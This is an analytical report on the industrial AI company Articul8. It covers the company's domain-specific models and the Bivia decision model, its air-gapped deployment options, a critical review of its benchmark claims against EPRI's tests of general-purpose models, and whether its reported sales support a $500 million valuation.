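
| Product | Purpose |
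|---|---|
| A8-Energy | Questions about power generation, storage and grids |
| A8-Semicon | Chip design, including writing Verilog |
| A8-SupplyChain | A family of models for supply chains, manufacturing and industrial processes |
| A8-Fin | Financial services |
| Engineering-standards model | Questions about ASME's technical codes |
| A8 Essential | A ready-made application for exploring a company's data without building software |
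| LLM-IQ | Comparing language models and recommending one for a task |
| Network Topology Agent | Turning network logs and diagrams into a map that staff can query |
| Table agent | Interpreting tables |
| Bivia | Small decisions inside a larger automated task |

The table agent is useful because industrial documents depend heavily on tables, which software often misreads. A pressure limit may be meaningless without the unit at the top of its column and a footnote that applies only to one size of pipe.

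LLM-IQ went on sale in Amazon's marketplace in July 2025, together with the network agent (Articul8, 2025). A user can ask in ordinary language which model is best at, for example, summarising financial documents, and get a recommendation based on test results in more than 25 kinds of task. AWS's sales listing, *Articul8 LLM-IQ Agent*, gives a price of $0.06 per successful request and suggests using the product to choose a model automatically for every question users send. At that price, recommendations for 10,000 questions would cost $600, which could easily exceed the saving from picking a cheaper model. LLM-IQ makes more sense as an occasional aid for a company deciding which model to adopt.

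The quality of the recommendations depends on the underlying test results. In the listing, Articul8 advertises "real-time" benchmarking but also describes the agent as searching an existing dataset of evaluations. The listed examples include GPT-4 and Claude 3, which OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced, though Articul8 may have added newer models without updating the listing. The listing had no customer reviews.

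Articul8's one project well outside industry is a model and platform for Sanskrit heritage, which it is developing with Madras Sanskrit College and which will belong to a separate Indian company. Subramaniyan told Business Standard that this company wanted to raise $30 million to $50 million in seed funding from existing and new investors, and that he expected to close the round by March 2027. Articul8 will initially transfer technology to the company, which will later have its own management. The seed funding would be separate from the Series B, although the project may take up some of Articul8's engineers' time.

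### A model for engineering standards

ASME publishes about 600 codes and standards, including the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which engineers around the world use to design equipment that won't burst. The standards are hard to search because a rule in one chapter may depend on a table in another, contain an exception for certain materials, and change in the next edition. An engineer needs both the answer and the exact clause it comes from, because an inspector may ask for the clause.

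A knowledge graph suits this material because it can link a rule to its table, its exceptions and the edition it comes from, so the software retrieves them together. Articul8 is using Data Perception to build such a graph from the standards and combining it with a domain-specific model. Engineers will be able to query the model directly. Companies will be able to connect the standards to their own design software through programming interfaces, including the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside data.

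The July announcement left the product's status unclear. ASME called it the first model of its kind, but also said the two organisations "are developing" it, and gave no release date or price. ASME mentioned early validation by several Fortune 500 companies without naming them or describing what they had tested.

The agreement could be worth more to Articul8 than another model on its list. ASME sells its standards and controls who may reproduce them, so a competitor who starts from the same Llama model can't simply copy the text. The agreement protects Articul8 less if ASME may also license the standards to other AI companies, and neither party has said whether it may.

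### Bivia, a model that chooses instead of writing

Bivia, the decision model that Articul8 launched in October, returns its answer in a single pass through the network, in a form that other software can use directly. A generative model needs a separate pass for each token of its answer, which wastes computation when the question is whether a photograph shows the right valve. Bivia still has to process the photograph, so it saves computation only in producing the answer.

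Developers can request eight kinds of result from Bivia, according to IT Business Net: a decision, a yes-or-no answer, a choice of one option, a score, a selection of every option that applies, a quote from a source, a marked region of an image, or a field extracted from a document. In the pump investigation, it might confirm that a repair note concerns the right machine, pick the agent to call next, or check whether the task is complete. It works on text, images, audio, video and sensor signals. Customers can also tune it to their own procedures and past decisions, but it will then learn from bad decisions as well as good ones.

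Each answer comes with a confidence score, and Bivia can decline to answer if it has too little evidence. Articul8 describes the scores as calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 90 per cent of answers scored 0.9 are correct. A company can use the scores to decide when to involve a person. Suppose that a wrong decision costs $200 and a human check costs $10. Acting on an answer with confidence p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $200, which is below $10 only when p is above 0.95. The company should therefore let the software act above 0.95 and send everything else to a person. If the model is overconfident and only 80 per cent of its answers scored 0.95 are correct, each automatic decision near that threshold costs $40 on average.

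Articul8 demonstrated Bivia on a 52-minute documentary filmed from the International Space Station. The model processed every frame in one request, about 75,000 images at 24 frames a second, and built an index that viewers could search for moments such as a glimpse of the aurora. The company argued that a system that sampled frames could have missed events lasting a few seconds, but sampling one frame a second, or 3,120 images, would still catch most of them. Processing every frame is more valuable for events that last a fraction of a second, such as a spark in machinery.

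Articul8 said that Bivia responds "immediately". It is unclear how many milliseconds a decision takes or what Articul8 charges for one, so the saving over a generative model is hard to estimate. Bivia has three operating modes, and the ones that use extra computation to check an answer are presumably slower than the basic one.

There is a real need for something like it. In a McKinsey survey that Articul8 cited, about one in five respondents said that running costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. Subramaniyan said in the Business Standard interview that every chief information officer reported a five- or six-fold rise in token costs in three months. He was speaking loosely, and he has a commercial interest in the claim because Articul8 sells a product meant to address those costs.

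Bivia also has competition. In September 2026, *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* (Daws, 2026) reported the launch of Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, a start-up whose founder helped to invent ChatGPT. Microsoft followed with Microsoft-Decision-1, which *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) described as a tool for routing, classifying, prioritising and verifying. Articul8 launched Bivia about six weeks after Jev. It has probably used such models internally for longer, as Subramaniyan says, but the timing of the public launch looks like a response to the other two. Bivia's best chance of standing out is with the engineering drawings and equipment images that Articul8's industrial customers already have.

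Articul8 says it built Bivia on "billions of decisions" made within its platform. It is unclear whether any came from customers' installations. If they did, Articul8 would need to explain how this fits with its promise that customers keep control of their data.

### Running the software inside a customer's own systems

Articul8 can host its platform for customers, or they can install it in a virtual private cloud, a closed-off section of a cloud provider's data centre that the customer controls. They can also run it on their own computers or on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. This choice goes back to the company's origin, when BCG wanted Intel's system inside its own data centres.

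A bank may want this control because its records contain customers' finances and its regulator holds it responsible for what suppliers do with them. Electric utilities more often worry about attacks on their equipment. Drawings that show which substations matter most would help an attacker, and many utilities keep the computers that control equipment off the internet to guard against such attacks. A utility may also need its diagnostic software most during a storm, when outside connections are likely to fail.

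Running the software inside a company's own environment takes a lot of hardware. Even compressed to one byte each, Maverick's parameters take up 400 gigabytes, the full memory of five 80-gigabyte AI chips, before the model reads any documents. In practice, the customer needs a server with eight such chips, and a second server if the service must keep running when one fails. Townsend notes that Articul8 supplies neither the machines nor the software that allocates them among users. A customer who runs the platform on its own premises therefore needs staff who can manage AI hardware, while a customer in a private cloud can rent the chips and leave much of that work to the provider.

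Updates are slower too, especially behind an air gap. Staff have to bring in each new version or security fix on a disk or similar device, scan it for malicious code, test it and install it. A disconnected system may therefore run for weeks with a known flaw, although the flaw is harder to exploit when nobody can reach the system from the internet. Articul8's engineers also can't log in remotely to fix faults.

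The isolation also limits which models ModelMesh can select. An air-gapped site cannot reach the servers that run the strongest general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, so it can use only models whose weights its supplier can deliver. AWS's account suggests that the base model Articul8 uses was already a year old in April 2026. Bivia may also be unavailable at these sites, since Articul8 launched it as an online service and it is unclear whether customers can install it themselves.

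Regulated companies can benefit from models that change slowly. A cloud provider may update or retire a model on its own schedule, so a procedure that worked in March may give different answers in June. A utility that controls its own copy can keep the version it has tested and rerun an old question if an investigator asks how the software reached its answer.

Articul8 holds a SOC 2 Type II certification, which means an auditor examined its security controls over a period of months. The certification is useful to customers who let Articul8 host the platform. When customers run the platform on their own premises, security depends mostly on their own controls, which the audit did not cover.

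Leaving Articul8 is not easy, even for a customer that controls its data. Townsend concluded that the knowledge graph, the trained models and the reasoning software are all proprietary, and that each makes it harder to replace the others. Other programs can call Articul8's agents through open standards, but a customer can't move ModelMesh to another supplier. Because The CTO Advisor does business with Articul8, it had little reason to exaggerate this problem, so its criticism deserves more weight than its praise. A customer that left would keep its original manuals and sensor records but would have to rebuild the links between them, including any corrections its engineers made over the years.

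The industrial software company that completed the Series B has taken on this dependence for its customers. Once it has built Articul8's platform into its products, it would have to redesign them to replace the platform.

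## Are Articul8's models more accurate than general-purpose ones?

Articul8's models probably beat the general-purpose models of 2024 and 2025 on some narrow industrial tasks, but nobody independent of the company appears to have confirmed this. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Articul8's energy or diagram models with the general-purpose models of late 2026, either.

The table lists the main comparisons Articul8 has made public, some of them through Amazon. Articul8 appears to have run every test itself and has not said how many questions or documents the tests contained. Outsiders can look up the size of only the finance test, because it is a public benchmark.

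| Published | Task | Articul8's result | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Labelling and ordering the steps of assembly work | 92% | Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o (lower, no scores) |
| June 2025 | Writing Verilog code | Twice the rivals' accuracy | DeepSeek-R1, Llama, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and Claude (no scores) |
| August 2025 | Questions about financial reports | 80.63% | GPT-OSS-120B: 75.85% |
| January 2026 | Regulatory and infrastructure topics in energy | 96.9% | Unnamed general-purpose models: 71.3% |
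| April 2026 | Articul8's own energy benchmark | 88% | Other language models |
| June 2026 | Industrial entity extraction | 96.9% | GPT-5: 71%; Llama 4 Scout: 62%; Llama 3.3-70B: 58% |
| June 2026 | Finding components in electrical diagrams | 70% precision, 78% recall | General-purpose models: below 1% on both |
| October 2026 | Choosing tools for an AI agent | 0.91 | Jev: 0.84 |
| October 2026 | Selected energy and Verilog tasks | 100% | None |

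### The 2025 results

Some early claims became stronger when they were repeated. When Articul8 (2025) launched its supply-chain models, it said they had improved reasoning about manufacturing sequences threefold over "traditional methods". Two months later, the Amazon article that HKU SPACE reposted described a threefold gain over general-purpose language models. These claims are quite different, because a traditional method could be an engineer using a spreadsheet.

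The semiconductor result has a similar problem. According to the article, A8-Semicon is twice as accurate as both open and proprietary models, but Amazon's short summary of the HKU SPACE article mentions only open-source ones. Without the scores, "twice" could mean 40 per cent accuracy compared with 20, or 90 compared with 45. Of the two, only the model with 90 per cent accuracy would be of much use to a chip designer.

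Articul8 also reported that its supply-chain models scored 89.1 per cent on MATH-500 and 80 per cent on AIME 2024, or 24 of 30 problems. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, though Articul8 described it as a test of real-world problem-solving. The scores are some evidence that the specialised training did not ruin the models' general reasoning, but very little evidence of how well the models would work in factories.

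The finance result is easier to check. According to the marketing blog God of Prompt, Articul8's finance model has 8 billion parameters and beat GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion, by nearly five points on the public benchmark FinQA. The standard FinQA test set has 1,147 questions, so a lead of that size is unlikely to be luck. But FinQA also includes thousands of public training questions in the same style. If Articul8 trained on those and OpenAI did not, the lead partly reflects that training. Even so, scoring slightly higher with a model a fifteenth of the size is a good result for a customer with a limited budget.

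### Is the 96.9 per cent one result or two?

In January 2026, Articul8 said A8-Energy had scored 96.9 per cent "across specialized regulatory and infrastructure topics", against 71.3 per cent for general-purpose alternatives. In June, Articul8 reported the same score, 96.9 per cent, for industrial entity extraction (picking out named items such as pumps, part numbers and locations from a document). GPT-5, the best of the three rivals, scored 71 per cent.

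Articul8 does not appear to have published a report on the January or June results, so they could come from two separate tests, but a single test is much more likely. If the tests were unrelated and each score could have fallen anywhere in a ten-point range, the chance of hitting 96.9 again to a tenth of a point would be about 1 in 100. The chance of the rival's score also rounding to 71 would be about 1 in 10, so the chance of both would be about 1 in 1,000.

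Both descriptions could fit the same test if the models had to extract items from documents about regulation and infrastructure. In that case the January wording was misleading, because most readers would have taken it to mean that the model answers questions about regulation correctly 97 per cent of the time. Finding the name of a substation in a document is much easier than saying which rules apply to it.

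If 96.9 and 71.3 are two models' scores on the same test, and each item was marked simply right or wrong, the test had at least 129 items. With 129 items, Articul8's model would have got 125 right and its rival 92. Even at that size, the margins of error would be about 3 points for Articul8 and 8 for the rival, so a gap of nearly 26 points would be far too large to put down to chance.

The test's set-up is a more serious concern than luck. Entity extraction depends heavily on conventions. In the phrase "main cooling-water pump 2B", the correct answer might be "pump", "pump 2B" or the whole phrase, and a model trained on the tester's convention will score well partly for that reason. GPT-5 could probably learn much of the convention from a page of instructions and a few worked examples, but Articul8 has not said what instructions it gave the rival models.

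The June comparison also left out the unmodified Llama 4 Maverick, the model Articul8 adapted to make A8-Energy. It used Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from the same family, instead. A score for Maverick would have shown how much Articul8's training added.

### What the 88 per cent measures

In the headline of its April 2026 customer story, AWS says Articul8 "detects equipment failures with 88% accuracy". Further down, it describes the same figure as the energy model's overall score on Articul8's energy benchmark, with a chart that breaks the score down by topic. The second description is almost certainly right, which would mean the figure measures how accurately the model answers questions about energy, not how accurately it detects equipment failures.

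Accuracy is a poor measure of failure detection because failures are rare. If 2 out of every 100 sensor records come from a machine that is about to fail, software that always predicts "no failure" is 98 per cent accurate but catches no failures. A plant manager needs to know what share of real failures the software catches and how many false alarms it raises.

Subramaniyan had shown an earlier chart of this kind at an industry event in October 2025. In Techstrong TV's *Why Uniqueness Defines the Future of Enterprise GenAI with Articul8*, a recording of the talk, he said that energy experts had supplied the tests, which covered ten categories, and that Articul8's model beat every general-purpose model, including GPT-5, in all of them. If the April benchmark was an updated version of this one, 96.9 per cent might be the model's score in its best categories and 88 per cent its average across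 all categories. That would fit the January description of the 96.9 per cent figure but not the June one.

He also said that each new general-purpose model had improved significantly on the one before, while Articul8 had not retrained its own model since launching it in March 2025. He presented this as a sign of resilience, and it is impressive that an older model stayed ahead for seven months. But if the general-purpose models were improving while Articul8's stayed the same, its lead was shrinking.

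### Finding components in electrical diagrams

A single-line diagram is a simplified drawing of an electrical system. One line represents all the wires of a circuit, and symbols mark the transformers, switches and circuit breakers. Utilities have huge numbers of these diagrams, often as scanned images, so software that turned them into searchable data would be valuable.

Articul8 reported a precision of 70 per cent and a recall of 78 per cent on this task, and called the result "production-quality". Recall is the share of real components that the software finds, so on a drawing with 100 components it finds 78 and misses 22. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, so it also makes about 33 false reports (78/0.7 gives about 111 reports in total).

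An engineer who wanted a correct list would therefore have to delete 33 entries and add 22. The deletions are fairly quick because the software can highlight each component it lists. The additions take longer because the engineer has to search the whole drawing for components the software missed. If the software has an independent 78 per cent chance of finding each component, it would find all 20 on a small drawing about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.78²⁰), so almost every drawing would need correction.

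"Production-quality" is defensible if it means a first draft that a person always checks, and if checking it is faster than starting from scratch. Articul8 has not published any measurement of the time saved. The label is wrong if the output is used without review, because a technician who relied on an unchecked list to cut power to equipment could miss a second supply line. Errors would also spread into the platform's knowledge graph.

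The rivals' scores of below 1 per cent may have more to do with difficulty locating components precisely than with difficulty recognising them. Tests of this kind usually count a component as found only if the box that the model draws around it overlaps closely with the correct one. A general-purpose model that correctly names a transformer but draws the box slightly to one side gets no credit for finding it and a penalty for a false report. Articul8 has not explained how it scored the test.

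Comparing Articul8's model with software made for reading engineering drawings would be more informative than comparing it with a general-purpose language model. Such software has existed for years. *Automatic Digitization of Engineering Diagrams Using Deep Learning and Graph* (Mani, 2020) describes an image-recognition network that classified common symbols in piping diagrams with over 90 per cent precision and recall. Piping diagrams use different symbols, and the network handled only common ones, so Articul8's task may well have been harder. But a utility choosing a product would still want to see it compared with software of this type.

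The difficulty also varies greatly with the drawings. According to *BlueprintSymVL* (2025), a benchmark for reading engineering blueprints, earlier tests lacked the crowded, overlapping and similar-looking symbols of real drawings, and wrongly assumed that all companies use standard symbols. Recall of 78 per cent would be disappointing on clean, modern drawings but might be excellent on fifty-year-old scans with a utility's private symbols.

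### Bivia's internal tests

Bivia, Articul8's decision model, scored 100 per cent on selected energy and Verilog tasks after training on data from those fields. Articul8 described these results as "in-distribution", meaning that the test data were of the same kind as the training data, and said that they do not show how the model performs on data it has not seen. The score shows that Bivia can learn a company's specific task, but not that it would handle a new type of valve or an unusual circuit.

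The comparison with TypeSafe's Jev is more useful because both models did the same work. Bivia scored 0.91 and Jev 0.84 in tests of whether an agent chose the right tools for a task. If the score is the share of correct decisions, Bivia made 9 mistakes per 100 decisions and Jev made 16. But the tasks were Articul8's internal workflows, and Articul8 built Bivia on decisions made within its own platform, so Jev might well score higher in a test built from TypeSafe's customers' requests.

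Articul8 also tested whether the models changed their answers when it presented the same options differently. It said that Jev and other leading decision models did so in about one in eight cases, and that Bivia never did. This consistency is an advantage for a company that needs to explain its decisions, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Developers can also build in this consistency, for example by having the model score each option separately so that the order cannot affect the answer.

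The market is changing too quickly for a win over one rival to last long. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) reports that developers released dozens of decision models after Jev, including one that an Amazon engineer built in a weekend. It also reports that Microsoft began a broad release of version 1.1 of its own model on 17 November, less than three weeks after Articul8 published its figures.

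### How well general-purpose models know the power industry

The best outside evidence comes from EPRI, the research institute that worked with Articul8 on its energy model. EPRI (2025) tested general-purpose models on more than 2,100 questions that 94 experts wrote on 35 topics, such as power generation and grid equipment. It ran each test three times per model and published margins of error.

EPRI first asked the models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with web search, and finally asked for open-ended answers, also with web search. The table gives four models' scores, taken from the slides of EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). Questions for experienced engineers counted twice as much as those for beginners, and questions for specialists counted three times as much.

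| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, web search | Open-ended, web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

The models lost 27 points on average when they had to write their own answers. Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If each question had four options, a model that could answer 84 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would score 88 per cent. GPT-5 scored only 67 per cent on open-ended questions, so it must often have identified a correct answer that it could not produce without the options.

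The models did even worse on the specialist questions. EPRI reported that the top models scored 46 to 71 per cent. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reported 63 per cent for GPT-5 and 46 to 59 per cent for the others. It is unclear why the upper figures differ, but both are too low for a utility to rely on a model alone for such questions.

Given these results, the comparison depends heavily on the format of Articul8's benchmark, which AWS did not specify. If the 88 per cent came from multiple-choice questions like EPRI's, the energy model would be level with the general-purpose models of 2025. If it came from open-ended questions of similar difficulty, the model would be more than 20 points ahead of GPT-5.

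EPRI's slides show that Llama 4 Maverick, the model Articul8 started from, scored 80 per cent on the multiple-choice questions before any modification. GPT-5, the leader, scored 86 per cent in the same chart. So Articul8 began with a model that could already answer most of the electricity questions, and it had to gain about six points to match GPT-5.

EPRI had some interest in the outcome. NVIDIA says that EPRI, Articul8 and NVIDIA were developing the energy models together, using EPRI's large library of research. Low scores for general-purpose models strengthen the argument for a specialised one. But EPRI published its method and reported high scores as readily as low ones.

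EPRI has not yet published a score for the specialised model. *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, a web page that EPRI updates as it tests new models, lists the comparison with "the Energy DSM" as still to come. The Energy DSM is almost certainly the model EPRI developed with Articul8. EPRI says the comparison will help determine where such models "offer measurable benefits", so it still treats Articul8's central claim as an open question.

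### Does specialised training usually help?

The history of specialised models should make buyers cautious. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on financial and general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Within months, outside researchers found that GPT-4, which had no known special training in finance, was much better at answering questions about company reports. OpenAI's model was far stronger overall, which mattered more than the excellence of Bloomberg's data.

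A 2024 study by Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they were adapted from, choosing the best instructions for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were clearly better in only about 12 per cent of comparisons and clearly worse in about 38 per cent. The rest were ties. Earlier studies had often used instructions that suited the medical model, which made medical training look more helpful than it was. Articul8's comparisons could have the same flaw.

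More recent results are more favourable to specialised models, especially on narrow tasks. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers trained further on a curated collection of energy texts. It outperformed the original Llama model on most of their tests, and they didn't need a large computing cluster. This supports the basic idea behind A8-Energy, but the original was a small model, so the result doesn't show that a specialised model would beat GPT-5.

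Cambridge Judge Business School reported a larger gain in September 2025. In a study by the Regulatory Genome Project, a small specialised model classified documents about money-laundering rules with 38 per cent higher accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six general-purpose models, at an eightieth of the cost. For documents about cryptocurrency, the advantage was 72 per cent. Because these are relative gains, not percentage points, and accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the best general-purpose model must have scored below 73 per cent on the first task and below 59 per cent on the second. The specialised model came from RegGenome, a company that grew out of the same project, so an interested party ran this test too.

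Classifying documents into fixed categories is an ideal task for a specialised model, because the categories are partly arbitrary and the model can learn them from examples. Entity extraction is similar. Diagnosing a failed pump suits a specialised model much less, since it takes general reasoning about physics and evidence as well as knowledge of the field. Articul8's lead is therefore most believable on extraction and least useful for predicting how well its models diagnose faults.

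### Could a general-purpose model catch up if it had the same documents?

Much of what Articul8 offers is access to material that general-purpose models were not trained on, such as a customer's maintenance records or EPRI's library. A general-purpose model can use this material too if other software finds the relevant pages and puts them in the prompt. This technique, called retrieval, is usually cheaper than training a model and lets a company switch to a better model when one appears.

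Subramaniyan argues that experts rely on knowledge nobody writes down. In his Techstrong TV talk, his example was a car designer asking whether a part meets its specification. A general-purpose model can compare the two documents and answer yes, but it may miss that no experienced engineer would make the part that way. The argument is plausible, but general-purpose models are trained on a vast number of engineering textbooks and forum discussions, and Articul8 has not published a test of this kind of judgement.

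He also showed a photograph of equipment for testing high-voltage cables. A leading general-purpose model mistook it for a bowling alley, while Articul8's energy model described it correctly. Subramaniyan admitted that the general-purpose model would not have made this mistake if someone had told it that the picture came from the energy industry, though he expected its description to be less precise. He argued that software has to describe thousands of images before anyone asks a question, and one bad description will mislead every later search. That risk is real, but in this case a power company can easily address it by adding a sentence to every prompt saying that the images come from a power company.

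EPRI's experiment gives some support to Subramaniyan's side. *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025), EPRI's summary of the results, reports that web search added only 2 to 4 points and warns that it also brought in misleading material, so access to documents did not make the models experts. But EPRI's experts drew the questions from public sources, which the models may already have read in training. Private maintenance records would give the models facts they could not have known, so retrieval might help far more in a real plant.

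Specialised software also had an advantage with tables. Subramaniyan estimated in October 2025 that general-purpose models got 80 to 90 per cent of the way to understanding a complicated table, and said the last 10 per cent was "close to impossible". He may have been right at the time, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

Cost is a stronger argument for specialisation than accuracy. According to an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE, A8-Semicon is 50 to 100 times smaller than the models it beat. Smaller models need fewer chips and respond faster. Two days after Bivia's launch, CNBC reported Subramaniyan's claim that Bivia takes about 100 milliseconds per decision and costs under $5 per million decisions. A company that makes a million checks a day might accept slightly lower accuracy at that price. This argument doesn't apply to the models Articul8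 adapted from Maverick.

Repeatability is harder to judge. Being able to keep the same version of a model for years is a clear benefit, but any open-weight model offers it. Articul8 mentioned repeatability tests when it launched its supply-chain models, but the only results it has published are from Bivia's consistency test.

The comparison also depends on where the customer runs the software. At an air-gapped site, Articul8 only has to beat the best open-weight model the customer could install. EPRI found that the top open models scored about 81 per cent on its multiple-choice questions in 2025, a few points behind the leading models. A modest improvement from specialised training could be worth paying for at such a site. An office with a secure cloud connection can choose from every model on the market, and Articul8 has yet to show that its models would be more accurate than the best of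 those.

### What a fair test would look like

A good test would separate Articul8's models from the software around them. A correct answer from the platform may be due to the energy model or to Data Perception, which found the right page. A tester could run Articul8's energy model and a leading general-purpose model from late 2026, each in Articul8's platform and again with an ordinary retrieval system. If the general-purpose model did equally well in the platform, customers would have little reason to pay for specialised training. A fifth run, with the unmodified Maverick in the platform, would measure what that training added.

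All the models should have the same documents and equally careful instructions. Experts should write open-ended questions from recent, unpublished records that no developer could have used for training. They should grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. About 700 questions would usually be enough to distinguish a model that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent. The tester should also ask each question several times in different words, and count confident wrong answers separately from "I don't know" responses.

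A test on diagrams should include old scans and non-standard symbols, and it should also compare the models with purpose-built drawing software. The most useful measure would be how long an engineer takes to produce a correct list with each system and without any of them, because a precision of 70 per cent might save hours or no time at all.

EPRI already has much of what such a test requires. It scores answers with Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, and can call on experts to review difficult cases, according to EPRI Journal. It also plans trials at member utilities to measure practical effects as well as accuracy. But it would need new questions for Articul8's model. The experts based some of the existing questions on EPRI's reports, and the model was trained on EPRI's library, so its training data may already include the answers.

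## Do the company's sales support a $500 million valuation?

Articul8's sales support a $500 million valuation only if they come close to the $57 million the company expected for 2026, and it does not appear to have said whether it is on course. The valuation would be moderate for a fast-growing software company with that level of sales, but it is high relative to the sales Articul8 had probably made when the first investors agreed to the price. All the figures below come from Articul8, directly or through the press, and no audited accounts are public.

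| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Revenue has "crossed eight figures", so at least $10 million | Subramaniyan, interviewed by Chowdhry |
| January 2026 | Over $90 million in total contract value (TCV), more than three times the 2024 level | Articul8 |
| January 2026 | 29 customers and $57 million in revenue expected for 2026 | SiliconANGLE |
| June 2026 | Over $100 million in cumulative TCV | Articul8 |
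| June 2026 | An eight-figure rise in annual recurring revenue (ARR) expected from the software partner | Articul8 |

### Is the $57 million revenue or ARR?

It is unclear which of the two SiliconANGLE meant. It wrote "revenue", which strictly means recognised revenue, but people often use the word loosely for ARR. Articul8's own January announcement did not include the figure.

The contract totals weakly suggest that the $57 million is ARR rather than 2026 revenue. If Articul8's contracts last three years and it delivers them evenly, the $90 million signed by January would bring in at most $30 million in 2026. A new contract signed mid-year would add only six months of revenue out of 36, or a sixth of its value. To earn the missing $27 million, Articul8 would have to sign about $160 million of new contracts, far more than it had sold in its first two years. Reaching an ARR of $57 million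 by December would take about half as much, because a new contract counts at its full yearly value from the day it starts.

The annual value of the $90 million depends on the length of the contracts, which Articul8 has not published. If they last 18 months on average, it is up to $60 million a year, and $57 million in recognised revenue looks quite achievable. But many customers would then have to decide within about a year whether to renew.

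An audit would settle what Articul8 earned in past years. Simplify's *Director of Finance*, a job advertisement for the company, lists duties including "GAAP compliance and audit readiness" (GAAP is the standard set of US accounting rules) and setting up rules for approving discounts. This suggests that Articul8 was still building its financial controls when it placed the advertisement, which is normal for a company of its age. The advertisement does not show whether an auditor has already examined the accounts.

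### How high is the price?

The table shows the $500 million pre-money valuation divided by several measures of sales. The two middle rows are illustrations based on the three-year contracts assumed above.

| Measure of sales | Amount | Valuation divided by sales |
|---|---|---|
| Articul8's expected figure for 2026 | $57 million | 8.8 |
| Recognised revenue in 2026 if ARR rises steadily from $30 million to $57 million | $43.5 million | 11.5 |
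| ARR in January 2026 if all contracts last three years | $30 million | 16.7 |
| The minimum revenue consistent with "eight figures" in late 2025 | $10 million | 50 |

The ratio of 8.8 is low for an AI start-up. Salient, a loan-processing company also valued at $500 million, had an ARR of $25 million, a ratio of 20, according to Lazarus's *How Salient, an AI loan processing startup valued at $500 million, grew* (2025). But Salient had already reached $25 million, while Articul8 was forecasting $57 million for the end of a year that had just begun. The third row is a fairer comparison, and there the two companies' ratios are close.

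A ratio to sales also leaves out costs. Articul8 told SiliconANGLE that customers can deploy custom AI software on its platform in under ten weeks. If Articul8's own engineers do much of that work, part of its revenue is closer to consulting than to software, and it will need more staff as it adds customers. If the company keeps 80 cents of each dollar after paying for computing and installation, sales of $57 million would leave $45.6 million for everything else, and the $500 million valuation would be about 11 times that amount. If it keeps only 50 cents, the valuation would be about 17.5 times what is left. Articul8 has not published its margins or said whether it makes a profit.

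Dividing $90 million by 29 customers gives an average of about $3.1 million each, or roughly $1 million a year over three years. Those are large contracts for a two-year-old company, and they suggest that at least some customers have gone well beyond trials. The typical customer may have committed to much less than the average. If three customers signed half of the total, the other 26 would average $1.7 million. The $90 million may also include contracts with companies that have since left and aren't among the 29. With so few customers, losing one large one would noticeably reduce sales.

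The least useful comparison is between the valuation and the $100 million in cumulative TCV, which gives a ratio of five. Articul8 has already delivered and billed for some of that work, so a new shareholder will not benefit from that portion.

### Has growth slowed?

The contract totals suggest that sales grew more slowly in early 2026 than in 2025. If total contract value more than tripled to $90 million, the 2024 total was below $30 million. Articul8 would then have signed over $60 million of contracts in 2025, or more than $5 million a month. Between the January and June announcements, the total rose from over $90 million to over $100 million. If both totals were close to those figures, Articul8 added about $2 million a month. Even a June total of $109 million would mean only about $3.6 million a month.

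A few months of slow sales in spring don't prove much, because large companies often sign contracts near the end of their financial year. The June total also seems to exclude the new software partner's contract, because Articul8 described the expected rise in ARR as "building on" the $100 million. A three-year commitment at $10 million a year would be worth $30 million. Including it would raise the pace to more than $7 million a month, but three-quarters of the new business would come from one customer.

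Estimates of staff numbers don't help much to settle the question. Simplify's *AIML Manager*, another job advertisement, showed Articul8's headcount growing by 10 per cent in six months and 20 per cent in a year. But Simplify also lists the company's total funding as $70 million, which treats the Series B target as money raised and leaves out the Series A. This error makes its headcount figures hard to trust, since staff numbers are harder to find out than funding.

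### What is the software partnership worth?

An eight-figure increase in ARR means at least $10 million a year. It could be as much as $99 million, but a company that expected $50 million would probably have chosen a description that implied a larger sum. At $10 million, the partnership would supply about 18 per cent of the $57 million forecast. It is unclear whether the forecast already included the deal. Articul8 was choosing among strategic partners in January, so it may have counted on one of them. If so, the partnership helps Articul8 reach the target but doesn't raise it.

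The income from the partner is also only "expected", whereas ARR normally counts contracts that customers have already signed. If the partner had committed to a fixed fee, Articul8 would have had a definite figure. Its income may instead depend on how many of the partner's customers buy the new products. For example, if 500 customers each brought Articul8 $20,000 a year, it would earn $10 million. Five hundred is a modest number for a partner with thousands of customers, but Articul8 will be part of the partner's "next-generation" software, and operators of power stations and refineries are slow to replace the systems that run their plants. The income could therefore arrive years later than investors assumed when they agreed the valuation in 2026.

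According to Hennessey's *iBase-t and Articul8 Join Forces on AI-Driven Manufacturing Solutions* (2025), Articul8 had already made a similar agreement in April 2025, to work on integrating its platform with Solumina, the production software iBase-t sells to aerospace and defence manufacturers. The June partner was therefore not the first industrial software maker to see some value in the product. Integration agreements can lead to a lot of sales or almost none, and it is unclear whether iBase-t's customers now use the combined software or how much Articul8 has earned from it.

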